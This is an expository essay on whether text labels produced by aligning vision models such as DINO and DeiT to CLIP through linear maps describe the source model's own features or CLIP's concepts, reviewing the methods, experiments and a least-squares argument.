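# Whose concepts appear when a vision model trained without language is described through CLIP

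## How a vision model trained without language is given text labels through CLIP

DINO is a computer-vision model trained on photographs without captions or class names. It turns each photograph into a feature vector, which in the version discussed here is a list of about two thousand unlabelled numbers. In *Text-To-Concept (and Back) via Cross-Model Alignment*, Moayeri, Rezaei and colleagues (2023) connected these vectors to text through CLIP, a second model whose training included text. They fitted a linear map from DINO's vectors to CLIP's, then compared the mapped vectors with CLIP's vector for the phrase "in a tree". This let them rank the thousand classes of ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, by how well they fit the phrase. The top-ranked classes were ones that often appear in trees.

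The procedure does not show whose concept this is. DINO may have its own feature for things in trees, which the map translated. The concept may instead be CLIP's, and the map may have built it from whatever in DINO's vectors correlated with it. Or the two models may have learned the same concept separately, because both learned from photographs of the same world. Anyone who uses such labels to find out what a vision model responds to needs to know which of these is true, since a label that reflects CLIP's concept could describe the photograph accurately but be misleading about DINO.

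The source model is the model under study. Source models include DINO, its successor DINOv2, and DeiT, which learned to sort ImageNet photographs into classes. DeiT's training used class labels, but only in the form of index numbers.

### CLIP and its joint space

In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) built CLIP from two networks. An image encoder turns an image into a vector, and a text encoder turns a sentence into a vector. A linear projection at the end of each encoder gives both vectors the same number of dimensions, so images and sentences share one space. The researchers trained CLIP on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. To get wide coverage, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 queries, starting from every word that occurs at least 100 times in English Wikipedia, and kept at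 most 20,000 pairs per query. The concepts available for labeling images with CLIP therefore depend on the text people write to accompany images.

Closeness in the joint space means cosine similarity. For two vectors $u$ and $v$,

$$\cos(u,v)=\frac{u\cdot v}{\lVert u\rVert\,\lVert v\rVert},$$

which is 1 when they point the same way, 0 when they are perpendicular and −1 when they are opposed. Length plays no part. At each training step Radford and colleagues took a batch of 32,768 pairs and computed the cosine similarity of every image with every text, a table of about a billion entries of which only the diagonal holds true pairs. They then adjusted both encoders to raise the diagonal and lower the rest. The loss treats each row as a multiple-choice question (which of these texts came with this image?) and each column as the reverse question. CLIP never has to produce the words of a caption,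 only to pick the right caption out of the batch.

After this training, a text vector can be used to detect a concept in an image. To tell cats from dogs, one embeds "a photo of a cat" and "a photo of a dog" and checks which vector is closer to the image's vector. *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) describes these text vectors as linear probes, which are sets of weights that are multiplied by the numbers in an image's vector and summed to give a score for a concept.

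Image vectors and text vectors occupy separate cones within CLIP's joint space, and some users correct for the gap between them. *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), for example, centres the image vectors and the concept vectors on their means before comparing them. The gap matters less for labelling, because a label depends on which text scores highest, not on the absolute score.

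### The text-to-concept procedure

DINO has no text encoder, so there is nothing in its own space to compare a phrase with. Moayeri and colleagues borrow CLIP's. They pass ImageNet's training photographs, without their labels, through the source model and through CLIP's image encoder. Each photograph $x$ then has two vectors, $f(x)$ from the source model and $g(x)$ from CLIP. The next step is to find a matrix $W$ and an offset $b$ that minimise the mean squared error over the set of photographs $D$:

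$$\min_{W,\,b}\ \frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{x\in D}\big\lVert W^{\top}f(x)+b-g(x)\big\rVert_2^2 .$$

This is a separate linear regression for each coordinate of CLIP's vector, with the source model's numbers as the predictors. $W$ and $b$ form the alignment map, and $W^{\top}f(x)+b$ is the aligned feature. The fit uses neither captions nor CLIP's text encoder. Words can be matched to the aligned features afterwards only because CLIP's image vectors already share a space with its text vectors. The researchers ran six passes of gradient descent after rescaling the vectors to a common variance, because some networks produce numbers that vary so little that rounding errors spoil the fit.

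A more flexible map would match CLIP more closely, but it could also compute things that the source model does not. Moayeri and colleagues therefore use only affine maps (a matrix and an offset), which they argue change the content of a vector very little. An affine map can rotate, stretch and shift vectors and discard directions, but it cannot multiply two of its inputs together or switch something on above a threshold. It can still take a weighted sum of two thousand numbers, and that sum may be a quantity that no part of the source model computes.

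To get a text embedding for a word, the researchers place it in several templates ("a bad photo of the …", "a … in a video game", "art of the …"), embed each sentence with CLIP's text encoder and average the results. For "in a tree", they append the phrase to each of seven templates and fill the gap with every ImageNet class name in turn, producing seven thousand sentences, some of them implausible. This should average out the objects and leave the setting.

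The last step is to compute the cosine similarity between aligned features and text vectors. In the DINO case, the researchers ranked images by their similarity to a fixed phrase, then averaged by class. Labeling an image instead means ranking every entry in a list of words and phrases (the candidate vocabulary) by its similarity to that image and taking the best match as the label. This method always returns a label, even when the fit is poor, and it cannot return a concept missing from the list. Moayeri and colleagues also tried doing without a list, by passing aligned vectors to an existing captioning system that uses a CLIP vector to steer the language model GPT-2. Most of their tests, though, use fixed lists of class names, and those who take the labels as facts about the source model rely mainly on the accuracy of the resulting classifiers.

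A line of algebra shows what a text score amounts to on the source model's side. For a text vector $t$ of length 1,

$$t\cdot\big(W^{\top}f(x)+b\big)=(Wt)\cdot f(x)+t\cdot b .$$

The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the source model's feature values, with weights $Wt$, plus a constant. For a fixed image, ranking texts by cosine is the same as ranking them by these sums, because dividing by the length of the aligned feature does not change their order. In effect, the alignment map turns each phrase in CLIP's space into a linear probe on the source model.

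### Labels for the parts of a network

The procedure so far describes a photograph's whole vector but does not show what each part of the network contributed to it. In *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023) worked out how to label the parts, at first for CLIP itself.

Their starting point is the architecture of the vision transformer. The network cuts an image into patches and processes them through a stack of layers, and each layer adds its output to a running vector instead of replacing it. Within a layer, several attention heads each collect information from across the patches, and a small feed-forward network called an MLP follows them. Because everything is added, the final representation $z$ is a sum:

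$$z=c_{0}+\sum_{l}\sum_{h}c_{l,h}+\sum_{l}c_{l,\mathrm{MLP}},$$

where $c_{l,h}$ is the contribution of head $h$ in layer $l$, $c_{l,\mathrm{MLP}}$ that of the layer's MLP, and $c_0$ whatever was there at the start. One step near the output, layer normalisation, is not strictly linear, since it divides by a standard deviation that depends on the whole vector. Gandelsman and colleagues treat that number as a constant for the given image, and the sum then goes through. In CLIP every contribution already lies in the joint space after the final projection, so one can compare it with text directly.

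Other vision transformers have no text encoder, and many have more complicated layers. *Decomposing and Interpreting Image Representations via Text in ViTs Beyond CLIP* (Balasubramanian, Basu and Feizi, 2024) handles the more complicated layers with an algorithm, RepDecompose, that starts from the final representation and works backwards through the record of operations that produced it. The algorithm splits the result of each linear operation into separate terms and stops at any nonlinear operation. Its output is a list of components and their contributions $c_i$, which add up to $z$. For DINO, DINOv2 and DeiT, the paper tracks 65 heads and MLPs near the end of the network and combines everything earlier into one remainder. It counts only direct contributions, so it leaves out any effect a head has through later heads.

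The second problem calls for an alignment map, and here Balasubramanian and colleagues depart from text-to-concept. Their method, CompAlign, gives each component a linear map $f_i$ of its own and trains all the maps together on the loss

$$L=\mathbb{E}\Big[1-\cos\Big(\sum_i f_i(c_i),\,z_{\mathrm{CLIP}}\Big)\Big]+\lambda\sum_i\big\lVert f_i^{\top}f_i-I\big\rVert_F .$$

The expectation is the average, over ImageNet images, of the cosine distance between the sum of the mapped contributions and CLIP's vector for the same image. The other term, weighted by $\lambda = 1/768$, is a penalty that grows as a map departs from orthogonality, meaning from being a pure rotation or reflection. Here $I$ is the identity matrix, and the subscript $F$ means the square root of the sum of squared entries.

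The penalty is there because CLIP supplies a target only for the sum. There is no CLIP vector that head 7 of layer 11 in DINO, for example, should match. With 65 free maps and components whose outputs overlap, many different sets of maps could produce nearly the same total. Suppose one head's output varies a great deal with shape and only slightly with texture. An unconstrained map could shrink the shape direction and magnify the texture direction if that brought the total closer to its target, and the head would then receive texture words. Balasubramanian and colleagues want the maps to preserve the relative size of features, which they state as two conditions. Within a component, if $\lVert u\rVert\le\lVert v\rVert$ then $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert\le\lVert f_i(v)\rVert$. Across components, if $\lVert u\rVert\le\lVert v\rVert$ then $\lVert f_i(u)\rVert\le\lVert f_j(v)\rVert$.

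They prove that these conditions force $f_i^{\top}f_i=kI$, with the same $k$ for every component. The first condition applies in both directions, so vectors of equal length must have images of equal length, which means that $f_i$ stretches every direction by the same factor. Applying the second condition to a single vector under two different maps shows that all components share this factor. A linear map that scales all lengths equally also preserves angles, which gives the result. The penalty sets $k$ to 1, which doesn't change the cosine distance because cosine distance ignores overall scale.

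In practice the maps can only approximate this ideal. If the source model's space has more dimensions than CLIP's, any linear map into CLIP's space must send some directions to zero, so it can't be exactly orthogonal in the theorem's sense. Moayeri and colleagues note that CLIP's space has fewer dimensions than those of most models they studied. How much of a component's internal ordering survives then depends on which directions the trained map sends to zero.

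Once the contributions are in CLIP's space, each component still has to be matched with text. A head has a different output for every image, so the text nearest to one output would describe that image and not the head. TextSpan, the algorithm of Gandelsman and colleagues, looks for the texts along which the head's output varies most. It takes a pool of candidate descriptions and the head's outputs for a large set of images, projects the descriptions onto the space that the outputs span, and computes the dot product of each description with each output. It first picks the description whose dot products vary most across images. It then subtracts the part along this description from all the outputs and all the other candidates, and repeats. The subtraction prevents a list of near-synonyms, since each new description has to account for variation that the earlier ones did not.

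The method uses variance because a head that produces the same output for every image does not help to tell images apart, even if that output lies close to some word. It resembles principal component analysis, a standard way of finding the main axes of variation in data, except that every axis must come from the pool. For CLIP, the pool held 3,498 sentences that the researchers obtained from ChatGPT, writing requests by hand for more when they noticed a pattern such as colours. When Balasubramanian and colleagues compared ways of aligning DeiT, they used the names of the ImageNet classes, embedded with CLIP's text encoder.

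They also score components for properties as an alternative to giving each a fixed label. For a property such as location, they embed several instances ("beach", "forest", "desert") and project both the component's mapped contribution and the mapped total onto the space that these text embeddings span. The score measures how well the two projections correlate over a set of images. A component can score high for several properties or low for all of them.

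### What a label can mean

The literature uses "feature" loosely, sometimes for the whole vector that a model returns for an image, as in "aligned feature", and sometimes for a visible property such as shape. When the question is whether a model *has* a feature, the word means a direction in the model's space along which its representation varies with some property of the images. A concept is a property that people can name. Features and concepts are linked by the assumption that networks represent concepts as directions, which Canizales and colleagues, following earlier work, call the linear representation hypothesis. Under this assumption, the cosine between an image's vector and a concept's vector can measure how strongly the concept is present in the image.

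A label like "in a tree" can be interpreted as any of three claims, each stronger than the last. The weakest is that the information is linearly decodable from the source model, meaning that some weighted sum of the model's numbers predicts whether the thing in the photograph is in a tree. The algebra above shows that a text score is such a sum, so a label that is correct on new photographs is direct evidence for this claim.

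Being able to predict "in a tree" from the source model's directions does not show that the model has a feature for it. For example, a model might have one direction for foliage, another for bark and a third for perching birds. A suitable sum of the three would predict "in a tree" quite well, even though nothing in the model corresponds to that concept as a unit. The distinction is not perfectly sharp, because any weighted sum of directions is also a direction. A reasonable test is whether the direction stands out when someone studies the source model without already having the concept in mind. Balasubramanian and colleagues concede that it is unclear whether one can identify directions within a component's contribution that are strongly tied to a given property.

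The third claim is that the source model uses the information, so its output would change if the information were removed. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, 2025) gives an example in which text-to-concept assigns the word "cushions" to a photograph that a classifier has recognised as a cat. The picture does contain cushions, and the classifier's vector evidently carries that information, but the presence of cushions is a poor reason to classify the photograph as a cat. DINO by itself outputs a vector rather than a classification, so a claim that the information is used must also specify what it is used for, such as classification by a model trained on DINO's vectors.

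Much of the recent work with the method keeps the same alignment map and tries to get from the weakest claim to the strongest. The December 2025 paper with the cat example fits the affine map of Moayeri and colleagues to several classifiers, two of them built on DINO. It finds the units that contribute most to the prediction, generates an artificial image that excites them, and labels that image instead of the photograph. *Zero-Shot Faithful Textual Explanations via Directional-Derivative Influence on Predictions* (Yamauchi, Kera and Kawamoto, May 2026), by the same three researchers, calls similarity in CLIP's space "correlational". It instead ranks phrases by how fast the classifier's score for the predicted class rises when its vector moves a small step in the direction that increases the match with the phrase. Canizales and colleagues, also in May 2026, fit the map by the same least-squares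 formula and fit a second one from CLIP back to the source model. They test whether the model uses a concept by erasing it from the representation and checking whether the prediction changes.

Unlike a cosine similarity, these tests give evidence about what the classifier uses, but they still rely on the alignment map for their labels. In the directional test, the map determines which direction in the classifier's space stands for "orange plumage". A high score shows that the classifier is sensitive to that direction, but it does not show whether "orange plumage" is the right name for it.

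## The view that the labels describe the source model

The first argument that a label such as "in a tree" describes DINO, the source model, is based on how the label is computed. CLIP's image encoder is used only to fit the alignment map. When someone later labels a new photograph, all the information about that photograph comes from the source model's vector. CLIP provides only the text vectors, which are the same for every photograph.

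### What a linear map can add

The alignment map turns each text vector $t$ into a linear probe with weights $Wt$, so every phrase corresponds to a fixed direction in the source model's own space. A photograph's score for a phrase measures how far the photograph's vector extends along that direction. If DINO gives two photographs the same vector, they receive the same score for every phrase, even if CLIP would distinguish them, so the map cannot recover a distinction that DINO has dropped. If their vectors differ by $\delta$, their scores for the phrase differ by $(Wt)\cdot\delta$. The map can only change how much weight each of DINO's numbers receives.

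The weights can be extreme, though. Suppose DINO's vectors vary with a standard deviation of 10 along a direction for foliage and only 0.1 along a direction for bark. A map that weights foliage by 1 and bark by 100 gives both the same influence on the score. A label based on that score would correctly indicate that DINO's vectors carry information about bark, but would greatly overstate how prominent bark is in them.

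Balasubramanian and colleagues limit this kind of magnification with an orthogonality penalty on the component maps, which the ordinary text-to-concept map lacks. For a component with contribution $c_i$ and map $f_i$, the score is $t\cdot f_i(c_i)=(f_i^{\top}t)\cdot c_i$. If the map were exactly orthogonal and $t$ had length 1, the direction $f_i^{\top}t$ would have length at most 1, so the score could vary no more than the component itself varies along that direction.

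There is also some evidence that a linear map captures a general relation between two models and does not have to be fitted to each concept separately. Moayeri and colleagues fitted maps from three models to SimCLR, another vision model trained without labels, using photographs from only some of ImageNet's classes. About a third of the classes were enough to match the accuracy reached with all of them, so the maps also worked for classes left out of the fit. This supports the labels only indirectly, because the target was a vision model and not CLIP.

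### Classifying images by name

The main evidence comes from zero-shot classification, in which a model sorts images into named classes without having seen labelled examples of them. Moayeri and colleagues used the class names as the candidate vocabulary. The source models had about 25 million parameters each and had learned only from ImageNet, which is about 0.3% the size of CLIP's training set. For comparison, the researchers ran the same test on the CLIP model that supplied the text vectors, which has about 80 million parameters.

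One task groups ImageNet's fine-grained classes into 17 broader ones, such as salamander, turtle and lizard. Self-supervised vision transformers, including versions of DINO, learned without class labels but put 85% of the images in the right class, where guessing would give about 6%. In a few cases, source models did better than CLIP itself. Both the source models and the alignment maps had learned from ImageNet photographs, but the models also did well on less familiar images, such as small pixelated photographs and black-and-white pictures of clothing.

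The researchers then tried tasks further from ImageNet's classes. On textures, colours and shapes, the source models did far better than chance, and most of them beat CLIP at naming colours. On handwritten digits and photographed house numbers, most were barely above chance. A ResNet trained to resist adversarial attacks (small changes to an image designed to fool a classifier) was about twice as accurate as the others on handwritten digits, but still far less accurate than CLIP, which itself did poorly. Moayeri and colleagues suggest that the models may not have learned what distinguishes one digit from another, because this would be of little use for interpreting ImageNet photographs.

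These results depart from CLIP's in both directions. The text vectors and prompts were the same for every model, so any difference in accuracy must come from the image side. The source models overtake CLIP on colours, whereas they would be expected to do somewhat worse than CLIP on every task if an aligned feature were just a blurred copy of CLIP's image vector. The digit result rules out the possibility that the map supplies whatever concept the text names, because the source models could not tell digits apart even with text vectors for "zero", "one" and "two". Together, the results seem to reflect what each source model has learned.

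The evidence for both ends of that profile is weaker than it seems. The colour test contained 11 images, each a uniform patch of a different colour, so a single image changes the accuracy by about nine percentage points. A uniform patch also has little in common with a photograph of a red car. When the same researchers tested attributes on real photographs, colours were among the least reliable.

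The digit result has two possible explanations. A source model's vectors may not encode which digit an image shows, or they may encode it along directions that the alignment map discards. The map was fitted on ImageNet photographs, where digits are rare and seldom matter, so preserving such directions would have done little to improve the fit. Training a classifier on the source model's vectors with digit labels would distinguish between the two explanations.

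Moayeri and colleagues' comparison of fitting methods shows that the second explanation is a real possibility. Instead of training a map to reproduce CLIP's image vectors, they trained an alternative to classify ImageNet photographs by matching them to the text vectors of their class names. Averaged over two ResNets and two vision transformers, the alternative was about 5% more accurate on tasks close to ImageNet, but about 11% less accurate on a group of unrelated tasks that included hair colour, textures, shapes and house numbers. The source models were the same, so the lost accuracy was due to the map. A failure to label something is therefore weak evidence that the source model's vectors lack the information, even though a correct label is good evidence that they carry it.

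### Attributes and class vectors

Class names are a coarse test, because a model can recognise a truck in many ways. RIVAL10, a set of ImageNet photographs in ten classes, allows a finer test because people have marked each image for 28 attributes, such as wheels or wings. Moayeri and colleagues scored every image for every attribute using the aligned features of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet's classes. They used the human annotations only to check the scores.

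The measure was AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen image with the attribute scores higher than a randomly chosen image without it. Chance is 0.5 and a perfect score is 1. The overall AUROC was 0.8, and 72% of the attributes reached at least 0.75. Attributes that name parts of an object did best, and some were close to perfect. This is direct evidence, measured against human judgement, that the information is linearly decodable. But wheels go with trucks and cars, and wings with birds and planes, so a direction that separates the classes would also predict many of the attributes. A high AUROC for "wheels" therefore doesn't show that the network represents wheels separately from vehicles.

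The researchers also trained a linear classifier to predict the ten classes from the 28 attribute scores alone. It reached 93.8% accuracy, compared with 94.5% for a linear classifier given the true attribute annotations. This shows that the scores retain nearly all the information needed to tell the classes apart. It is weaker evidence that each score measures the attribute it is named after, because 28 other measurements of a ResNet-50 vector might separate the ten classes just as well.

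An ImageNet classifier ends with one weight vector per class and scores an image for a class by taking the dot product of the class's vector with the image's vector. These class vectors lie in the source model's space and do not come from any single photograph. In another experiment, Moayeri and colleagues passed them through the alignment map and then to the captioning system based on GPT-2, which produced one word for each. Crowd workers saw a collage of images from the class and judged whether the word was relevant. They accepted 95.14% of the words for a ResNet-50, 94.48% for Swin, a type of vision transformer, and 92.18% for a DINO transformer. DINO's own training involves no classes, so its class vectors must come from a classifier fitted on top of its features.

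This result is harder to attribute to the visible content of a photograph, because the input was a direction that helps decide a classification. The map was trained only on the vectors of photographs, yet it sent these directions to roughly the right region of CLIP's space. The study supports the broad subject of a label more than its precise wording, because the workers judged relevance, and "dog" is relevant to any of ImageNet's many dog breeds.

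### Retrieving images with selected components

All of these tests pass the source model's features through the map before measuring anything. Balasubramanian and colleagues added a test that uses the map to select which parts of the network to use, but not to compare the images.

They first scored each component for properties such as pattern, fabric and shape, using the correlation method that relies on CLIP's text vectors. For a given property $p$, they wanted components that scored high on $p$ and low on everything else. If $s_{i,p}$ is the score of component $i$ for property $p$, they ranked components by the gap

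$$\min_{p'\neq p}\,(s_{i,p}-s_{i,p'}),$$

which is large only when the component scores well above its next-best property. They then added up the original, unmapped contributions of the top few components, $z_p=\sum_i c_i$, and looked for the images whose $z_p$ had the highest cosine similarity to that of a reference image.

For a handbag with a leopard print, the components selected for pattern retrieved leopards, while those selected for fabric retrieved other bags made of similar glossy material. For a ball with a spiral design, the pattern components retrieved other spirals and the shape components retrieved similarly shaped objects. Balasubramanian and colleagues conclude that the components are specialised and that this "is not a result of the CLIP alignment procedure".

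The examples support the claim that the components differ from one another, because the differences appeared in a comparison made entirely in the source model's space. If the property scores were unrelated to the components, it would be surprising if the "pattern" components matched a handbag with a leopard. However, these are selected examples, and the researchers judged similarity by eye. They also adjusted the number of components for each reference image so that the results resembled it in some ways but not all. Two images usually resemble each other in several ways, and someone who knows that the components are labeled "pattern" will tend to notice the pattern. A stronger test would fix the number of components in advance and ask people who had not seen the labels what the retrieved images have in common.

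The researchers also used the component scores to locate the evidence for a word within an image. Each component's contribution is a sum over tokens, the vectors that correspond to patches of the image, so a word's score can be split by token and drawn as a heat map. For both DeiT and DINO, the heat maps for ImageNet class names outlined the named objects more accurately than two established methods did. This links the score for an object's name to the part of the image that shows the object. Tokens match patches only approximately, because by the later layers each token also contains information from other parts of the image.

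### Removing the "location" components

The Waterbirds experiment goes further by changing the source model's representation and measuring the effect. The dataset consists of birds cut out of photographs and pasted onto land or water backgrounds. The task is to classify each bird as a waterbird or a landbird. Models tend to do better when the background fits the bird, which shows that they partly rely on the background.

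Balasubramanian and colleagues selected the ten components in each model that were most associated with "location" and least with "bird". They represented location with the words "sea", "beach", "forest", "desert", "city", "sky" and "marsh". They then replaced each selected component's contribution with its average over the dataset. Accuracy in the worst of the four combinations of bird and background rose from 0.733 to 0.815 for DeiT, from 0.800 to 0.911 for DINO and from 0.967 to 0.978 for DINOv2. Average accuracy over the four groups also rose, for example from 0.900 to 0.938 for DINO.

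The results for the separate groups are more informative than the worst-group figure:

| Bird and background | DeiT | DINO | DINOv2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbird on water | 0.985 → 0.971 | 0.985 → 0.944 | 0.994 → 0.989 |
| Waterbird on land | 0.733 → 0.815 | 0.800 → 0.911 | 0.967 → 0.981 |
| Landbird on water | 0.787 → 0.886 | 0.832 → 0.943 | 0.971 → 0.978 |
| Landbird on land | 0.991 → 0.980 | 0.982 → 0.956 | 1.000 → 0.997 |

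In all three models, accuracy rose where the background was misleading and fell slightly where it was helpful, as one would expect if the removed components carried information about the background. For DINO, the accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land shrank from 18.5 percentage points to 3.3. For DeiT it shrank from 25.2 to 15.6, so much background information must remain elsewhere in that model. DINOv2 made few errors to begin with, and its changes are around one point. Changes this small are hard to interpret because the paper gives no error bars.

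Balasubramanian and colleagues also do not report an important control, which is to remove ten randomly chosen components, about a sixth of the 65 they track in each model. Random removal would probably also remove information about the bird and so reduce accuracy in every group, but this is a guess. Repeating it many times would show how often an arbitrary set of ten produces the pattern in the table. A useful second control would be to remove components with low "bird" scores, whatever their "location" scores. The selection rule combined the two scores, so without this control one can't tell how much of the effect is due to the location label and how much to sparing the components that identify birds.

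The paper also leaves out how the experiment turned the models' vectors into a choice between waterbird and landbird. This matters for DINO and DINOv2, which have no classes of their own. The measured effect is independent of CLIP if a classifier worked directly on their vectors, but not if the choice depended on CLIP's text vectors and the alignment map.

Even with these gaps filled, the experiment would test the word "location" only loosely. Removing the components chosen using CLIP-based scores reduced the influence of the background, which is good evidence that the scores pick out something real in the source model. But components that respond to large areas of blue and green, or to the texture of water and leaves, would also score well for "sea" and "forest" and have the same effect when removed. A different word might therefore describe the components better than "location". Testing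 them on land and water backgrounds with matched colours could separate these possibilities.

### How later work relies on the map

Later users of the method have mostly assumed that the map is good. In *Concept-based Analysis of Neural Networks via Vision-Language Models*, Mangal, Narodytska and colleagues (2024) took directions for 18 RIVAL10 attributes from CLIP's text encoder and used an affine map to apply them to a ResNet18. They aimed to prove formally that the network satisfies conditions stated in terms of such concepts. A proof about the direction labelled "metallic" applies to metallic things only if the label is right.

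Hu, Gopinath and colleagues (2025), in *Debugging and Runtime Analysis of Neural Networks with VLMs (A Case Study)*, used the same kind of map to find out why a ResNet18 misclassifies images. They divided the network into an encoder, which produces a vector of 512 numbers, and a final linear layer, which chooses among ten classes. They examined images that the network misclassified and CLIP classified correctly. If the encoder's output, once mapped into CLIP's space, was closest to the correct class name, they attributed the mistake to the final layer. Otherwise, they attributed it to the encoder. By this rule, the encoder was responsible for about 40% of ordinary misclassifications and 90% of those caused by adversarial changes to the image.

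The rule depends on an explicit assumption that the map is "of high quality". If the map is poor for some images, their supposed encoder errors could be errors of the map. A more basic problem is that the map followed by a comparison with class names is itself a linear classifier on the 512 numbers, like the network's final layer. So an "encoder error" is a case where two linear classifiers both fail, and a third might succeed.

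Hu and colleagues offer some evidence that the concept scores are related to the network's behaviour. For each image, they recorded which concept in every pair scored higher, then compared the resulting pattern with the typical patterns for correct and incorrect classifications. This detected mistakes with about 80% accuracy. The scores evidently contain information about when the network will fail, though they could do so even if some of the concept names were wrong.

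Canizales and colleagues (2026) assume that the spaces of vision models and CLIP "can be accurately mapped to each other". Their erasure test requires accurate mapping into CLIP's space and back, and they designed a sanity check to judge the quality of the maps. Their explanations can be revealing, since "harbour" alone was enough to preserve the classification of some ships, and "forest" that of some deer.

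Their experiments also test the premise less directly. They analysed only images whose classification could be preserved after mapping into CLIP's space and back with every concept kept. One of their erasure methods rebuilds each vector as a sum of a few concept vectors before removing any of them. For VGG19, an older image classifier, this often changed the prediction even with nothing erased, and the researchers stopped using the method for that network. At least in that case, a short list of named concepts left out something the classifier needed.

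A comparison in the 2025 paper by Yamauchi and colleagues partly supports the view. For the same photograph of a Bedlington terrier, their method gave a ResNet-50 and a standard vision transformer labels about the coat, such as its texture and silver-grey colour. It gave a DINO transformer labels about the sheep-like face and narrow muzzle. CLIP was the same in each case, so the differences must come from the source models, their separate alignment maps or the artificial images that the method generates.

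On 100 photographs, Yamauchi and colleagues compared labels from their new method with ordinary text-to-concept labels, using randomly drawn labels as a control. For one of the measures, they used an image generator to turn each set of labels into a picture, passed the picture through the classifier, and computed the cosine similarity between its features and those of the artificial image made for the prediction. For a ResNet-50, the random labels scored 0.587, text-to-concept 0.603 and the new method 0.638. For a ResNet-18, text-to-concept scored 0.570, slightly below the random labels at 0.573.

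The comparison favours the new method because that method supplied the artificial images used as the standard. The random labels were also hard to beat, since they came from lists of plausible descriptions for the predicted classes. Even so, the small margins suggest that a label for a photograph's whole vector reveals little about what drove the classification. They don't count against the weaker claim that the information is linearly decodable.

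## The view that the labels describe CLIP

Sammani, Fischer and Deligiannis hold in *CLIP-Free, Label Free, Unsupervised Concept Bottleneck Models* that CLIP defines the property a text label names, even when the label fits a new photograph. In their view, text-to-concept "amounts to interpreting the CLIP model itself rather than the classifier". They also warn that CLIP's biases may carry over to the model under study. For instance, CLIP has a typographic bias, meaning that writing in a picture can sway its scores more than the object shown. The labels might make DINO appear to have the same bias. Sammani and colleagues state the objection briefly and without a proof, but the formula for a least-squares fit gives it a firmer basis.

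### The alignment map as a predictor of CLIP's scores

Through the alignment map, each text vector $t$ corresponds to a direction $Wt$ in the source model's space. To see what determines this direction, let $s_t(x)=t\cdot g(x)$ be the score that CLIP gives photograph $x$ for the text, using its own image encoder. If nothing else constrains the fit, the matrix that minimises the squared error is

$$W=\mathrm{Cov}(f)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,g).$$

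Here $\mathrm{Cov}(f)$ records how the source model's numbers vary with one another over the training photographs, and $\mathrm{Cov}(f,g)$ records how each of them varies with each of CLIP's numbers. Multiplying by $t$ gives

$$Wt=\mathrm{Cov}(f)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,g)\,t=\mathrm{Cov}(f)^{-1}\,\mathrm{Cov}(f,s_t),$$

because the covariance with a weighted sum is the weighted sum of the covariances.

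The last expression is the standard formula for predicting a single quantity, $s_t$, from $f$. Someone could get the same direction for "in a tree" by using CLIP to score every ImageNet photograph against the phrase, then fitting a linear probe that predicts those scores from DINO's vectors. The alignment map does this for every phrase at once.

The probe is applied to DINO's vector for a new photograph, but CLIP's scores define the concept. If CLIP gives high scores for "in a tree" to birds on telephone wires, the probe will put weight on whatever in DINO's vectors correlates with birds on wires, because no step of the fit checks whether there is a tree.

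The identity is exact for a single map fitted by plain least squares. Moayeri and colleagues added a small penalty of strength $\lambda$ on large weights, which changes the inverse to $(\mathrm{Cov}(f)+\lambda I)^{-1}$. $Wt$ is still a probe for CLIP's score, with slightly smaller weights. The score $s_t$ is not divided by the length of CLIP's image vector, so it equals the cosine times that length.

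For the component-wise method of Balasubramanian and colleagues, the identity holds only loosely. The loss is not a squared error, and the orthogonality penalty can prevent a map from predicting CLIP as well as possible. CLIP's scores also don't directly determine the direction that "forest" receives inside one attention head, because only the sum of the components is fitted to CLIP's vectors. But the penalty is equally low for every rotation, so that fit still determines which rotation each component gets.

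### A source model that encodes only the class

The objection is strongest when the source model does not encode the named property at all. For example, a source model might encode only the ImageNet class of a photograph, using a vector with a 1 in the position for that class and a 0 everywhere else (a "one-hot" vector). All zebra photographs then have the same vector, so the map sends them all to the same point. The point that minimises the squared error is the average of CLIP's vectors for zebra photographs, so every zebra photograph receives CLIP's average zebra score for "striped".

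The scores below are invented. They cover two classes with three photographs each.

| Photograph | Stripes visible | CLIP's score for "striped" | Score after alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zebra from the side | yes | 0.31 | 0.28 |
| Zebra in close-up | yes | 0.33 | 0.28 |
| Zebra covered in mud | no | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| Horse in a field | no | 0.15 | 0.18 |
| Horse in a stable | no | 0.14 | 0.18 |
| Horse under a striped blanket | yes | 0.25 | 0.18 |

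The source model has no information about stripes beyond the class. It doesn't distinguish the muddy zebra from the clean ones or detect the stripes on the blanket. Yet its representations of zebras all score well above those of horses for "striped", and with a suitable candidate vocabulary, "striped" could be their text label.

A model like this can do very well on a standard test. Suppose, again with invented figures, that stripes are visible in 95% of zebra photographs and 5% of horse photographs, and that there are equally many of each. If one striped and one unstriped photograph are drawn at random, the probability that the striped one is a zebra and the unstriped one a horse is 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the scores then put them in the right order. The probability that both are of the same class is 0.095, in which case their scores tie and the pair counts as half. The AUROC is 0.9025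 + 0.0475 = 0.95. Among zebras alone it would be 0.5, which is chance.

Real source models encode much more than the class, so the example shows only what a high score doesn't rule out. But class names can also introduce attribute words in practice. Sammani and colleagues built a labelling method without CLIP by fitting a map from a classifier's features to a text encoder, using class names as the only text. For a photograph of a scorpion, one of the top concepts described a venomous animal. A photograph cannot show that a scorpion is venomous, so the word must come from the text encoder's associations with scorpions.

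CLIP's scores also depend heavily on the class, which adds to the problem because the probe learns to predict those scores. *Helping CLIP See Both the Forest and the Trees* (Xue, Han and colleagues, 2025) compared prompts that name a class, such as "a photo of a bird", with prompts that give only a description, such as "a red beak and striped wings". CLIP picked the right class 78.24% of the time from names and 24.31% from descriptions. The comparison somewhat understates how well CLIP uses descriptions, because a description may fit several classes or mention a part that the photograph does not show.

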